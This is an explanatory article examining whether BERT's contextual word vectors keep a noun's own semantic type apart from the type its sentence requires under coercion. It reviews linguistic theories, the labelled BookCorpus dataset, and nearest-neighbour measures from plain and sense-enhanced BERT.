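# Does BERT Separate the Type a Noun Has from the Type Its Sentence Requires?

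## Noun types, sentence contexts and BERT's word vectors

"I ate the pizza", "I finished the pizza" and "I liked the pizza" differ only in the verb. The noun names a food in all three, but the verbs normally combine with different kinds of noun. "Eat" needs something edible. "Finish" usually goes with an activity, as in "finish the race", so a listener who hears "I finished the pizza" supplies one, most likely eating. "Like" goes with almost anything, including a pizza, a teacher, a city or an idea.

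Linguists describe such facts with semantic types, broad categories such as food, activity, human and location. Chen and Yavaş (2026), in *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, distinguish two types for each occurrence of a noun. The lexical type is the one the noun has by itself, such as food for "pizza". The contextual type is the one that the rest of the sentence requires or suggests for the noun's position. One can find it by covering the noun and considering what would fit the gap. A food fits after "I ate the", an activity after "I finished the", and nearly anything after "I liked the". The test is rough, since many people would complete "I finished the" with "book" or "beer". A sentence is matching if the two types are the same, and unrestricted if the context accepts a noun of almost any type.

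A predicate, such as a verb or an adjective, places a selectional restriction on its argument, which must belong to a certain type. Breaking the restriction often produces nonsense, as in "The rock died". But "I finished the pizza" is ordinary English, even though "finish" normally requires an activity and a pizza is an object. Interpreting a noun with a predicate that normally selects another type is called coercion. Coercion can also involve a container standing for its contents, as in "I drank the bottle", an example from *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026).

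BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in a sentence. One question about how it represents meaning is whether the vector for "pizza" in "finished the pizza" separately records both the food that the noun names and the activity that "finished" calls for. This question bears on an older dispute among linguists over what happens to a noun under coercion.

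### Two accounts of coercion

Chen and Yavaş sort the theories by where the adjustment takes place. In the linguist James Pustejovsky's Generative Lexicon and in Modern Type Theory, as Zhaohui Luo applies it to language, the noun itself changes type. In Nicholas Asher's Type Composition Logic and in frame semantics, the noun keeps its type and the predication (how the verb and noun combine) changes.

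*The Generative Lexicon* (Pustejovsky, 1991) treats the verb as a function and the noun phrase as its argument. If the noun phrase has the type the verb requires, the two combine directly. If not, an available operation may convert it to that type. Otherwise there is a type error. The operations come from the noun's "qualia structure", an entry that lists what a thing consists of, what distinguishes it from other things, what it is for and how it comes into being. A novel is for reading and comes into being by writing, so "John began a novel" can mean that he began to read or write one. In symbols, begin(novel) fails and begin(Q(novel)) succeeds, where Q returns the event of reading or writing. "Mary began a rock" is odd because the entry for "rock" contains no suitable event. For "sandwich", *Semantic Coercion in Language* (Pustejovsky and Jezek, 2008) lists eating as the purpose and making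 as the origin. The entry for "pizza" would presumably look the same, and "finish" would then convert the pizza into the event of eating it.

Modern Type Theory reaches a similar result by a different method. In Luo (2012), *Formal semantics in modern type theories with coercive subtyping*, common nouns are themselves types, so a particular book is an object of type Book. A coercion c from type A to type B is a function that lets an object a of type A appear where a function f expects an object of type B, so that f(a) equals f(c(a)). Asher and Luo, in *Formalization of Coercions in Lexical Semantics*, analyze "Julie enjoyed a book". The verb requires an event, and a coercion called "reading" from Book to Event supplies one. The sentence is then well formed, because enjoy(j, x) equals enjoy(j, reading(x)). Julie might instead have enjoyed writing the book. The theory permits only one coercion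 between two types in a given context, so the context must determine which one applies.

Asher and Luo also give the main argument against a simple shift of the noun. In "Julie enjoyed a book. It was a mystery", the pronoun refers to the book. Had "a book" come to denote an event, "it" would have nothing suitable to refer to. Shifting the verb works no better. If "enjoyed" meant "enjoyed doing something with", then "Julie enjoyed a book and watching a movie" would have Julie doing something with watching a movie. Type Composition Logic therefore leaves both meanings alone and inserts material between them. Applied to the pizza, its logical form is roughly:

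∃x ∃e (pizza(x) ∧ finish(I, e) ∧ φ(I, x, e))

There is a pizza x and an event e, the speaker finished e, and φ is a relation between speaker, pizza and event that the context supplies, normally eating. The pizza remains an object in this analysis and does not become an event. Counting supports this, because "George enjoyed many books last weekend" cannot mean that he enjoyed one book on many occasions. Nouns that have two types at once behave differently. "Book" is both a physical object and a body of information, and the verb can change which of these we count. Someone who has stolen every mathematics book in the library has taken physical volumes, while someone who has mastered every one has learned their contents, which is possible without visiting the library.

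Frame semantics represents meanings as networks of attributes and values. In *A Frame-Based Model of Inherent Polysemy, Copredication and Argument Coercion*, Chen, Kallmeyer and Osswald (2022) let "finish" apply either to an event that the noun already supplies or to a new activity in which the noun's referent takes part. Finishing the pizza requires a new activity, and the frame for "pizza" doesn't change. This flexibility is useful for their example "Kim just finished a bad automatic summary", where two different events attach to one unchanged noun. Kim may have finished grading the summary, while "automatic" describes how it was produced.

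These accounts might suggest different predictions about BERT. If the noun shifts, the vector for "pizza" after "finished" should come to resemble the vectors of activity nouns such as "party" and "meeting". The linguist Laura Michaelis's Override Principle, which Bonial and colleagues adopt, would predict the same, since it holds that the meaning of a mismatched word conforms to the structure around it. If only the predication changes, the vector should still resemble those of other foods, and information about the eating should be elsewhere, perhaps in the verb's vector.

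But none of these theories is about vectors, so the predictions also assume that a type in a logical form corresponds to some property of the vector at the noun's position. There are two reasons to be careful with this assumption. First, the theories differ less than the grouping suggests. Asher and Luo point out that both of their systems keep the original meaning available alongside the coerced one, so a vector that carried both types would be consistent with either. Second, BERT routinely mixes information between positions, so the vector for "pizza" could contain some trace of "finished" whichever theory is right about English.

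BERT learns from the distribution of words in text, which adds another complication. Pustejovsky and Jezek argue that this distribution is not enough to explain coercion, because coercion puts words into contexts where they would otherwise not appear. English speakers ring a doctor, but also the police, a flat and Chicago. A model that learns from distribution might give "doctor" and "Chicago" similar vectors after "ring" because both occur there, even if no operation inside it resembles a change of type. Evidence from BERT can make one account look more natural as a description of the model, but it cannot decide between them as theories of meaning.

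### How BERT computes a noun vector

BERT represents text as word pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Frequent words stay whole and rarer ones are split. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "less". Each piece has a vector that BERT learned in training and that is the same in every sentence. The model adds a vector for the piece's position and another for whether it belongs to the first or second of two text segments. "Pizza" is the fourth word in each of the three opening sentences, so its input vector is identical in all of them, and any difference that appears later comes from the verb.

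The difference arises in the layers. The base version of BERT has twelve, and at every position each layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers. A layer begins with self-attention: for each position, the model computes weights over all the positions in the input and uses them to form a weighted sum of information from those positions. A small neural network then transforms the result. Attention runs in both directions, so the vector for a noun can take in words before it and after it. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, stress a further detail of the design. Each of these two steps adds its output to the vector it received and then rescales the sum:

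output = LayerNorm(x + f(x))

Here x is the incoming vector and f is the attention step or the small network. Because x stays in the sum, some of the information in the word's initial vector can last through all twelve layers.

BERT produces contextualised embeddings, with a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. The noun vector is the contextualised embedding of a noun in a particular sentence. Researchers can also replace the noun with a mask symbol and take the vector that BERT computes at that position. This masked vector depends only on the context.

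The mask symbol comes from BERT's training. Devlin and colleagues trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, mainly by having it restore missing words, but also by having it judge whether one passage really followed another. They chose 15% of the word pieces at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with the mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT had to predict the original piece in every case.

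When the mask hides the noun in "I ate the pizza", BERT has only the context to go on, and a vector that marks the position as one for a food makes a good guess more likely. When the noun is visible, BERT cannot tell from the input whether it will have to predict that word, or whether the word is the original. Among the visible pieces that count towards the training score, half are originals and half are random replacements, so a good prediction depends on both which word is there and whether it suits its surroundings. The visible noun also helps BERT predict neighbouring words. If the mask hides "ate", the best clue to the missing verb is that its object is a food. Training therefore favours noun vectors that carry information about both the word and what its context calls for. Devlin and colleagues argue similarly that the procedure forces BERT to keep a contextual representation of every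 input token, and that leaving some words unchanged biases the representation towards the word actually observed.

In one test of the mixture, BERT's developers used its vectors, without training the model further, as input to a system that finds names in text. The system scored 94.9 when BERT had been trained with the standard mixture and 94.0 when it had been trained with the mask symbol every time. The difference is small, and finding names has little to do with noun types. BERT's training also doesn't directly require it to learn types. It could in principle do well by learning which particular words tend to go with "ate" and which with "finished". Grouping nouns into foods and activities would be a compact way to store these patterns, but whether BERT does so has to be tested.

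### Reading a type from a vector

Researchers usually study such questions with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the vectors of a frozen model, meaning one that does not change while the classifier learns. The simplest probe learns a weight vector w and a constant b for each type, computes the score w · v + b for a noun vector v, and picks the type with the highest score. Researchers then test the probe on vectors that were not used in training. If it does clearly better than guessing, the vectors contain information that can be used to predict the label.

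A probe tests whether a type can be read from a vector, but not how far the type determines which vectors lie close together. Suppose that one of a vector's 768 numbers marked food nouns perfectly and the other 767 had nothing to do with type. A probe could use that number to identify food nouns without error, but the distance between two vectors, which depends on all 768, would hardly reflect type. Closeness in BERT does follow meaning to some degree. Mickus and colleagues, using the larger version of the model, averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences and found that the similarity of these averages had a correlation of 0.705 with human ratings of word similarity. However, about 26% of individual occurrences fitted another word's vectors better than those of their own word. A word's vector also depended on whether the word was in the first or second segment of the input, which has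 no bearing on its meaning. Two noun vectors may therefore be near each other, or far apart, for reasons unrelated to type.

A vector can contain information about a type without that information affecting the words BERT predicts. A probe cannot show whether BERT uses the information, because it tests only whether the information is in the vector. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the information and checking whether the predictions change.

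All three questions share a difficulty in telling lexical from contextual type, because the two match in most sentences. People mostly eat foods and attend events. Chen and Yavaş labelled both types by hand in a set of sentences from books and counted 88% as matching. In "I ate the pizza", for example, "food" is both the noun's own type and the type its context requires. A probe that had learned only one of the two types would still name the other correctly in every matching sentence. It might even have memorised the label for the word "pizza" without learning any type at all. High accuracy on ordinary text is compatible with each of these possibilities. "I finished the pizza" can separate the two types, because the noun is a food but the context requires an activity. In "I liked the pizza", only the noun indicates a type.

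## A labelled set of sentences in which the two types can differ

To find sentences in which the two types differ, Chen and Yavaş started from nouns of ten types: human, animal, food, artifact, location, info, activity, process, state and mood. "Info" covers nouns such as "message", "rumor" and "idea". Their poster about the study arranges the types in a tree that first divides entities into objects and events. Humans and animals are animate objects, foods and artifacts are physical ones, and locations and info are abstract ones. Activities and processes are "motional" events, while moods and states are static. They presumed this hierarchy and suggested that their method could test it. Parts of it are debatable, since it makes a cave an abstract object, but it gives some idea of which confusions are mild, such as mistaking a food for an artifact rather than for a mood.

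They aimed for five to ten fairly frequent nouns per type. Their published lists contain 100 nouns, ranging from six for mood to thirteen for food. They intended to use only nouns with a single type, which excludes nouns like "book". A few assignments are still odd. "Cigarette" is listed as a food, although "She lit a" does not require a food, and "school" is listed as a location, although a school can also be an institution or the people in it.

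For each noun they drew 20 random sentences from BookCorpus, a large collection of self-published books. They then removed by hand sentences that closely resembled others in syntax and meaning or used the noun in a different sense. This left 10 to 16 sentences per noun and 1,589 in all. Removing the other senses keeps each noun's lexical type constant, but it also means that the word alone determines the type. For this reason, some studies test their probes on nouns absent from the training data.

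### The gap test and its four labels

The choice of nouns settled the lexical types, so Chen and Yavaş only had to annotate the contextual types. To do this, they hid the noun and asked what could fill the gap. In "The conference with James Stickley lasted for more than an hour", "meeting", "match" and "argument" could all replace "conference". These words suggest an activity, which is also the lexical type of "conference", so the sentence is matching.

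Where the gap required a different type, they recorded that type and labelled the sentence as coercion or as other mismatch, which covers metaphor and similar cases. They gave unrestricted sentences no contextual type.

| Label | Example | Lexical type | Contextual type | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | "The **conference** with James Stickley lasted for more than an hour" | activity | activity | 1,410 |
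| Coercion | "One moment the **stadium** was roaring" | location | human | 81 |
| Other mismatch | "I'm not a social **butterfly**" | animal | human | 16 |
| Unrestricted | "Perhaps you just need a **linguist**" | human | none | 82 |

### How a probe could score 93.6% without using context

Leaving out the unrestricted sentences, 1,507 have a definite contextual type. Suppose a probe ignores the context and always answers with the noun's lexical type. Its accuracy on contextual type would be:

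1,410 / (1,410 + 81 + 16) = 1,410 / 1,507 = 93.6%

This probe, which ignores context, would be wrong on all 97 mismatch sentences, but someone who saw only its overall accuracy might well conclude that noun vectors contain the contextual type. Suppose a second probe uses the context imperfectly and is right on 90% of both the matching and the mismatch sentences. Its overall accuracy would be lower than the first probe's, even though its accuracy on the mismatch sentences would be 90% rather than zero.

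Recording which wrong label a probe outputs is also useful. If it outputs "location" for the roaring stadium, it has probably detected the noun's own type, whereas "mood" would suggest that it detects neither type reliably. The unrestricted sentences provide a further check because they have no correct contextual type. If a probe keeps outputting the noun's own type for them, it is presumably getting that type from the noun. Chen and Yavaş did not train a probe, but they reported their results separately for each label when they compared which noun vectors lie close together.

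There are only 97 mismatch sentences, so each is worth about one percentage point of accuracy, and an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Ten types also allow 90 pairings of a lexical type with a different contextual type. The dataset's 81 coercions cannot cover them all, let alone show whether a food noun in an activity context behaves like a location noun in a human context.

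One remedy is to collect mismatches on purpose. Pustejovsky, Rumshisky and colleagues did this for a competition in detecting coercion, described in *SemEval-2010 Task 7* (2010). They took English sentences from the British National Corpus and raised the share of coercions to about 30% (314 of 1,039 test cases). A baseline that never predicted coercion scored only 69%.

### Is a roaring stadium coercion or metonymy?

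Chen and Yavaş count the stadium sentence as coercion, but they put place metonymy, the use of a place's name for something related to it, under other mismatch. Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, a collection of 6,000 labelled sentences from Wikipedia, give "the stadium erupted" as an example of metonymy, with the location standing for the people in it. The two uses of "stadium" don't seem to differ in any relevant way.

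Other researchers do not separate coercion from metonymy. Pustejovsky and colleagues classify "The White House denied this statement" as a coercion from location to human, and describe a similar example as involving "a type coercion or a metonymy". In *GLML*, an earlier set of annotation guidelines, Pustejovsky, Rumshisky and colleagues (2008) say that most of the standard categories of metonymy for places and organisations fit within their scheme for coercion. Both terms can describe the same sentence because "coercion" refers to the clash between predicate and noun, while "metonymy" refers to the relation a listener uses to resolve that clash, such as the one between a place and its occupants.

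The split between 81 and 16 therefore depends partly on convention, but the total of 97 and the 93.6% do not. The convention matters more for the dispute among linguists over whether the noun changes type. Finishing a pizza involves an event of eating in addition to the pizza, whereas a roaring stadium only involves people in place of the building. Results from one kind of sentence may not hold for the other, and Chen and Yavaş do not say how many of their 81 coercions are of each kind.

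### Does the gap test show what a verb requires?

With the noun hidden, "One moment the ___ was roaring" accepts "crowd" (a group of humans), "engine" (an artifact), "lion" (an animal) and "storm" (a process). "Human" is the answer only if annotators go by the most natural filler. The definition Chen and Yavaş use allows this because it covers the type that a context "requires or suggests", but a selectional restriction is supposed to be a requirement.

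*Shades of Zero* (2025) illustrates the difference with a hamster and a refrigerator. A hamster cannot lift a refrigerator because of how the physical world works. Saying that it entertains one breaks a selectional restriction, because "entertain" needs an object with a mind. The distinction is controversial, since people can find figurative meanings for such sentences and a theory with only one kind of knowledge would be simpler. Language models provide some evidence for it. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), they were better at recognising implausible sentences that broke a selectional restriction than ones that described something merely unlikely.

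Possibility and typicality are hard to separate in ordinary sentences because typical events are also possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) therefore used sentences that independently varied whether an event was possible and whether it was typical. The models' predictions did not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. The gap test does not separate possibility from typicality, so a vector that agrees with the test's labels might reflect a verb's requirement or just the words that usually appear nearby.

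The two criteria can give different labels for "finish". Chen and Yavaş discuss the sentence "I finished the bottle off in two gulps". The contextual type is activity according to the verb's usual restriction, but someone filling the gap in "I finished the ___ off in two gulps" would write "beer" or "milk", not "meeting". Chen and Yavaş acknowledge this conflict, noting that "finish" points to an activity while "gulps" still implies a bottle.

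Pustejovsky and colleagues avoided it by giving each verb a fixed template, such as "human finishes event", and asking annotators whether the noun belonged to the type in the template. This is more consistent, but it ignores the rest of the sentence and makes the required type predictable from the verb. Their English data used only five verbs ("arrive at", "cancel", "deny", "finish" and "hear"), and the one system that entered the competition identified the required type perfectly.

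### Would other annotators agree?

Chen and Yavaş report neither how many people labelled the sentences nor how often they agreed. This is a real gap, because coercion has proved difficult to label. Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020), in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers whether 200 natural sentences with verbs such as "start" and "finish" left an event unstated. They measured agreement with kappa:

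κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.18.

A second attempt used 76 pairs of sentences made from BookCorpus. One sentence in each pair spelled out the event and the other left it out, and workers judged whether the two described the same thing. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.24, whereas earlier studies with similar methods had reached 0.61 to 0.7. Three workers gave three different answers about a man who "finished his case", where "case" could mean a legal argument or a bag. When Elazar and colleagues labelled some of the pairs themselves, their agreement was about as low.

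Annotators agree more when the definitions are clear and the question is narrower. In Jezek and Quochi's *Capturing Coercions in Texts*, student annotators chose the usual type of the noun in nearly 3,900 Italian sentences, and a judge settled disagreements. Kappa was 0.87 overall and above 0.9 for most verbs that select a human, but 0.73 for "finire" (finish) and only 0.13 for "concludere" (conclude). Most disagreements involved nouns with two possible types, such as "romanzo" (novel), which one annotator called a document and another called information. Chen and Yavaş avoided much of this problem through their choice of nouns. Neither study measured agreement on the question used in the gap test, so their figures can only suggest a range.

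Raw agreement would not settle this either. Two people who assigned the four labels at random, in this dataset's proportions, would agree 79% of the time because "matching" is so common. Kappa corrects for chance, but it can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. Bonial and colleagues had this problem when two annotators agreed on 88.3% of items, so they reported an adjusted kappa of 0.77 instead.

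Annotator agreement on the mismatch labels would be the most informative figure here. If a second annotator moved 3% of the matching sentences into the mismatch group, that group would grow from 97 to about 139. Chen and Yavaş plan to release the full dataset once a venue accepts the paper, and other researchers could then relabel it.

### Natural and constructed sentences

Sentences from books contain coercions that a linguist might not think to invent, and they give a rough idea of how rarely the two types differ. But they vary in many ways at once. For example, a sentence about a passenger is likely to mention a bus, and Chen and Yavaş found that such associations affect which noun vectors are close together.

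BookCorpus is also an unusual sample of English. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) found only 7,185 unique books among the 11,038 the corpus supposedly contains, and found that romance novels are overrepresented. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT partly on BookCorpus, so the model's training data probably included many of these sentences with their nouns in place.

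Constructed sentences give a researcher more control. Chen and Yavaş explain the labels in their poster with "I ate the apple", "I finished the apple" and "I liked the apple", which differ only in the verb. A researcher can also write as many mismatch sentences as matching ones, which would lower the score of the probe that ignores context from 93.6% to 50%. Using each noun in several contexts would also prevent a probe from inferring the contextual type from the noun alone.

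Bonial and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of short passages with invented nouns. In one passage, Jim rinses a "glempkit", puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, which establishes that it is a container. Then he sips it. In the other, the noun first appears as a substance and then as something that can chip, like a container. Annotators preferred the first kind of passage in 94% of their judgements. No model can have memorised the type of "glempkit", but that type has to come from the earlier sentences, so the noun's type and the type its sentence requires both depend on context. BERT would also split the unfamiliar word into pieces that have their own associations.

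Controlled sentences also have drawbacks. If "finished" always signals an activity, a probe can memorise the verb, much as it could memorise the noun "pizza". Short sentences lack details like "in two gulps", which often determine how people understand a coercion. Altering natural sentences can make them unnatural. Elazar and colleagues made some of their examples by deleting a verb, which turned "I started taking deep breaths" into "I started deep breaths".

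Ghosh and Jiang found a workable compromise for metonymy by searching Wikipedia for sentences in which chosen nouns and verbs occurred together. They took the first words from 509 handmade sentence pairs by Pedinotti and Lenci, including "the man sips the glass", and used a language model to generate more of the same kind. Their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.83, and the final set contains 1,715 metonymic sentences, far more than the 97 mismatches from BookCorpus. The sentences are naturally worded, but their proportions don't reflect natural usage, and they cover only the combinations of noun and verb that the search included.

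## Which nouns lie close together in BERT's vector space

After labelling both types, Chen and Yavaş took each noun's vector in BERT and found the ten most similar vectors of other nouns. They counted how many of these neighbours had the noun's lexical type and how many had its contextual type. If the neighbours of "pizza" after "finished" are mostly "cake" and "rice", its position depends more on the food it names than on the activity the verb requires, whereas if they are mostly "party" and "meeting", the verb has changed its position a lot.

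### From a sentence to ten neighbours

They ran all 1,589 sentences through the base version of BERT and averaged the noun's vectors from the last four layers. If BERT had split the noun into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors first. Researchers often average these layers in work on word meaning, but this can hide differences between the layers. A contextual type that was prominent in the ninth layer and faint in the twelfth would look only moderately strong in the average.

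To compare two vectors u and v, they used cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Chen and Yavaş built a graph by linking each noun occurrence to the ten others with the highest cosine similarity. The links run one way, because a "meeting" sentence can be among the ten nearest to a "conference" sentence without the reverse being true.

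They did not allow links between occurrences of the same noun. Each noun has 10 to 16 sentences, so without this rule the other "pizza" sentences could have taken most or all of the ten places. The counts would have shown only that BERT gives one word similar vectors in different sentences. The rule doesn't remove the influence of the word itself. "Pizza" may still be near "cake" because the two words are alike in general, whatever their sentences require.

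Chen and Yavaş define two measures. Neighbor Type Probability (NTP) is the share of an occurrence's neighbours that have a given type t:

NTP(t, v) = (number of v's ten neighbours with type t) / 10

The result can be called the noun's lexical share when t is the noun's own type, and its contextual share when t is the type its context requires. The formula assigns each neighbour one type, presumably its lexical type. Most sentences in the dataset are matching, so it rarely matters which type the formula uses.

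Neighbor Type Entropy (NTE) measures how mixed the neighbours are:

NTE(v) = −Σ NTP(t, v) × log NTP(t, v)

The sum runs over the ten types, and a type with no neighbours adds nothing. Suppose that the stadium in "One moment the stadium was roaring" had five location neighbours, three human neighbours and two artifact neighbours. The lexical share would be 0.5, the contextual share 0.3 and the share of artifacts 0.2. In natural logarithms, the entropy would be:

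−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten neighbours had the same type, the entropy would be 0. Entropy depends on how the neighbours are split among types, not on which types they are, so five humans, three locations and two artifacts would also give 1.03.

Chen and Yavaş don't state which logarithm they used, but it was probably base 2, which gives 1.49 for the example. If they had used natural logarithms, their highest average, 1.96, would be above the average of about 1.77 for ten neighbours drawn at random from ten equally common types. It would be strange for BERT's neighbours to be more mixed than random ones. In base 2, the random average is about 2.55.

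### Four graphs, two of them from a retrained BERT

Chen and Yavaş built one graph from BERT's ordinary noun vectors and another from its masked vectors, which depend only on the context. They then did the same with "sense-enhanced BERT", a version Yavaş had helped create earlier.

Yavas, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance*, started from supersenses, which are broad categories such as animal, food and artifact in the lexical database WordNet. "Bass" is an artifact in "she plays the bass" and an animal in "this fish is a bass". They continued BERT's training on SemCor, a collection of sentences in which words carry WordNet labels. They froze the first eight layers, so only the last four could change, the same four that Chen and Yavaş average.

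They tried two training methods. In predictive training, they added a classifier on top of BERT and adjusted the model to help it name the correct supersense. In contrastive training, they adjusted the similarities directly. For an occurrence i and another occurrence p with the same supersense, the quantity to minimise is:

−log [ exp(cos(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(i, a)/τ) ]

The sum covers every other noun or verb occurrence a in the same training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much weight the closest ones get. The quantity is small if i is much closer to p than to the rest. Before the extra training, two words with the same supersense had an average cosine similarity of 0.33. Predictive training raised this to 0.52 and contrastive training to 0.72. Chen and Yavaş do not say which version they used.

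*SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) is a different model with a similar name. During its original training, it predicted the supersenses of hidden words as well as the words themselves.

Only the two graphs from plain BERT are direct evidence of what BERT learned from ordinary text. If foods are near other foods in sense-enhanced BERT, that is mostly because the extra training rewarded it. The two graphs from sense-enhanced BERT are still useful for comparison, because they show roughly what to expect when semantic category strongly affects distance.

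### The neighbours of a coerced noun

The table gives the average shares and entropies that Chen and Yavaş report for each graph. In matching sentences, the contextual type is the same as the lexical type, so one figure covers both.

| Vectors | Sentences | Lexical share | Contextual share | Other types | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, noun visible | Matching | 63% | same | 37% | 0.96 |
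| | Coercion | 50% | 17% | 33% | 1.14 |
| | Other mismatch | 54% | 23% | 23% | 0.99 |
| | Unrestricted | 49% | none | 51% | 1.16 |
| BERT, noun masked | Matching | 39% | same | 61% | 1.71 |
| | Coercion | 18% | 36% | 46% | 1.67 |
| | Other mismatch | 9% | 47% | 44% | 1.64 |
| | Unrestricted | 14% | none | 86% | 1.96 |
| Sense-enhanced, noun visible | Matching | 81% | same | 19% | 0.61 |
| | Coercion | 65% | 18% | 17% | 0.85 |
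| | Other mismatch | 50% | 41% | 8% | 0.65 |
| | Unrestricted | 65% | none | 35% | 0.83 |
| Sense-enhanced, noun masked | Matching | 44% | same | 56% | 1.45 |
| | Coercion | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.49 |
| | Other mismatch | 11% | 55% | 34% | 1.42 |
| | Unrestricted | 18% | none | 82% | 1.77 |

If neighbours were random, about one in ten would share a noun's lexical type. In BERT, 63% do when the sentences are matching, so type is clearly related to closeness. The share varies greatly between types. Averaging the published results for individual nouns gives 92% for animals, 90% for activities and 87% for foods, but only 31% for processes and 26% for states. For example, 92% of the neighbours of "pizza" are foods, while "sleep", listed as a process, has no process neighbours.

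For coerced nouns in plain BERT, half of the neighbours have the lexical type and 17% have the contextual type. When the noun is masked, 18% have the lexical type and 36% have the contextual type. The 36% is close to the 39% for matching sentences with the noun masked, so the contexts of coerced nouns seem to indicate the required type about as clearly as ordinary contexts do. BERT evidently picks up some information about that type from the rest of the sentence, but it is unclear how much of this information the vector of a visible noun contains.

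The fall in lexical share from 63% to 50% may not mean that the contextual type competes with the noun's own, because the share is 49% even in unrestricted sentences, which have no contextual type. A context that gives the noun little support might lower the share whether or not it requires a different type.

Compared with matching sentences, the lexical type loses 13 points in coercion sentences, and the contextual type gains almost exactly that share. In matching sentences, the nine other types divide the remaining 37% of neighbours, or about 4% each. In coercion sentences, the contextual type has 17%, while the other eight divide 33%, still about 4% each. In unrestricted sentences, the nine other types have nearly 6% each. This comparison suggests that a coercing context pulls the noun vector towards the type it requires.

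A simpler explanation, though, is that a noun may be close to its contextual type in any sentence. Averaged over all its sentences, only 37.5% of the neighbours of "stadium" are locations. If many of the others are humans even in sentences about driving past a stadium, then human neighbours in "the stadium was roaring" are not evidence that "roaring" had an effect. The mix of nouns could also matter, since some nouns are coerced more often than others and the lexical share ranges from 0% for "sleep" to 100% for "cat". Comparing each noun's coerced occurrences with its occurrences in sentences that require its lexical type would address both problems, but Chen and Yavaş report only averages across nouns.

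They compared entropies with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank higher than those in another. With the noun visible, coerced nouns had significantly higher entropy, meaning a more even mix of neighbours, than nouns in matching sentences (p < 0.01 in plain BERT), but did not differ significantly from nouns in unrestricted sentences. With the noun masked, coercion and matching sentences did not differ significantly, and both had lower entropy than unrestricted sentences. Sense-enhanced BERT gave the same pattern. Coercion and other mismatches did not differ significantly in any graph, although there were only 16 other mismatches.

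The pattern makes sense because a masked noun's vector comes from its context, which favours one type in matching and coercion sentences but leaves many types open in unrestricted ones. When the noun is visible, only in matching sentences do the noun and context favour the same type. Chen and Yavaş suggest that high entropy with the noun visible, combined with low entropy with it masked, could help detect coercion.

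This would be difficult for single sentences, because in plain BERT the averages for matching and coercion differ by only 0.18, while replacing one of ten same-type neighbours with one of another type raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 in base 2. The p-values are probably too low. The test assumes independent observations, but the 1,589 sentences contain only 100 nouns, and sentences with the same noun tend to have similar neighbours. A test that treated the noun as the unit, or shuffled labels only within each noun, would be more convincing.

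Chen and Yavaş also used ten neighbours throughout. They say they did not systematically evaluate other numbers, but expect their comparisons to hold for those too. They may be right, but this would be easy to check. With ten neighbours, each one changes a share by ten percentage points, and several can be sentences containing the same noun.

### Why "student" is near "classroom" and "elephant" is near "omelette"

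Some nouns in the graph lie mostly near nouns of other types. Only 9% of the neighbours of "student" in plain BERT are human. Most are places, mainly "classroom" and "school". "Passenger" has 15% human neighbours and is mostly near "bus" and "truck". These words appear in the same situations and often in the same sentences, so a model that learns words from their contexts is likely to give them similar vectors.

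In sense-enhanced BERT, all the neighbours of "student" are human nouns, so the extra training can outweigh this association. For "passenger", only 44% are. Some nouns get worse, such as "road", which falls from 44% to 23%.

Such associations make results for coercion sentences harder to interpret. In a sentence about finishing a pizza at a party, the verb "finish" requires an activity, and "party" names one. If "pizza" then has "party" among its neighbours, the cause might be the verb, the mention of a party or the general association between parties and pizza. Neighbour counts cannot distinguish these causes, and several are often present in the same natural sentence.

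Masked vectors have a different problem, which is that they may lie close together because the hidden nouns follow the same article. When Chen and Yavaş hid "elephant", its neighbours were often hidden occurrences of "omelette" and "explosion", which also follow "an". The article helps BERT guess the hidden word, which must begin with a vowel sound, but it is irrelevant to the noun's type.

Chen and Yavaş also used the sense-enhanced graph to look for relations between types. Artifacts were close to foods and locations, while processes, states and moods formed a cluster. They found it interesting that info was close to mood, because type hierarchies in linguistics rarely link the two. They built a new type hierarchy from these results and applied the method to nouns that are hard to classify. "Alien" had 39% human neighbours and "robot" had 34% artifact neighbours, and the two nouns were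 often near each other. However, the supersense labels influenced all of these distances, so the hierarchy may partly reflect WordNet's categories and is weaker evidence about plain BERT.

### Do coerced nouns keep their type?

Chen and Yavaş tentatively conclude that a coerced noun keeps its lexical type, because half of its neighbours have that type and only 17% have its contextual type. They add that confirming this will take more research. In their poster, they put it more strongly and attribute the change to the interpretation, not the noun. Their conclusion would favour the theories in which a pizza that someone finishes remains a food.

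The numbers are evidence against one simple possibility, that BERT gives "pizza" after "finished" the vector of a typical activity noun. They provide much less support for a theory of coercion. Since information about a visible word can last through all of BERT's layers, we would expect the noun to stay near similar nouns even if the model also represented a change of type.

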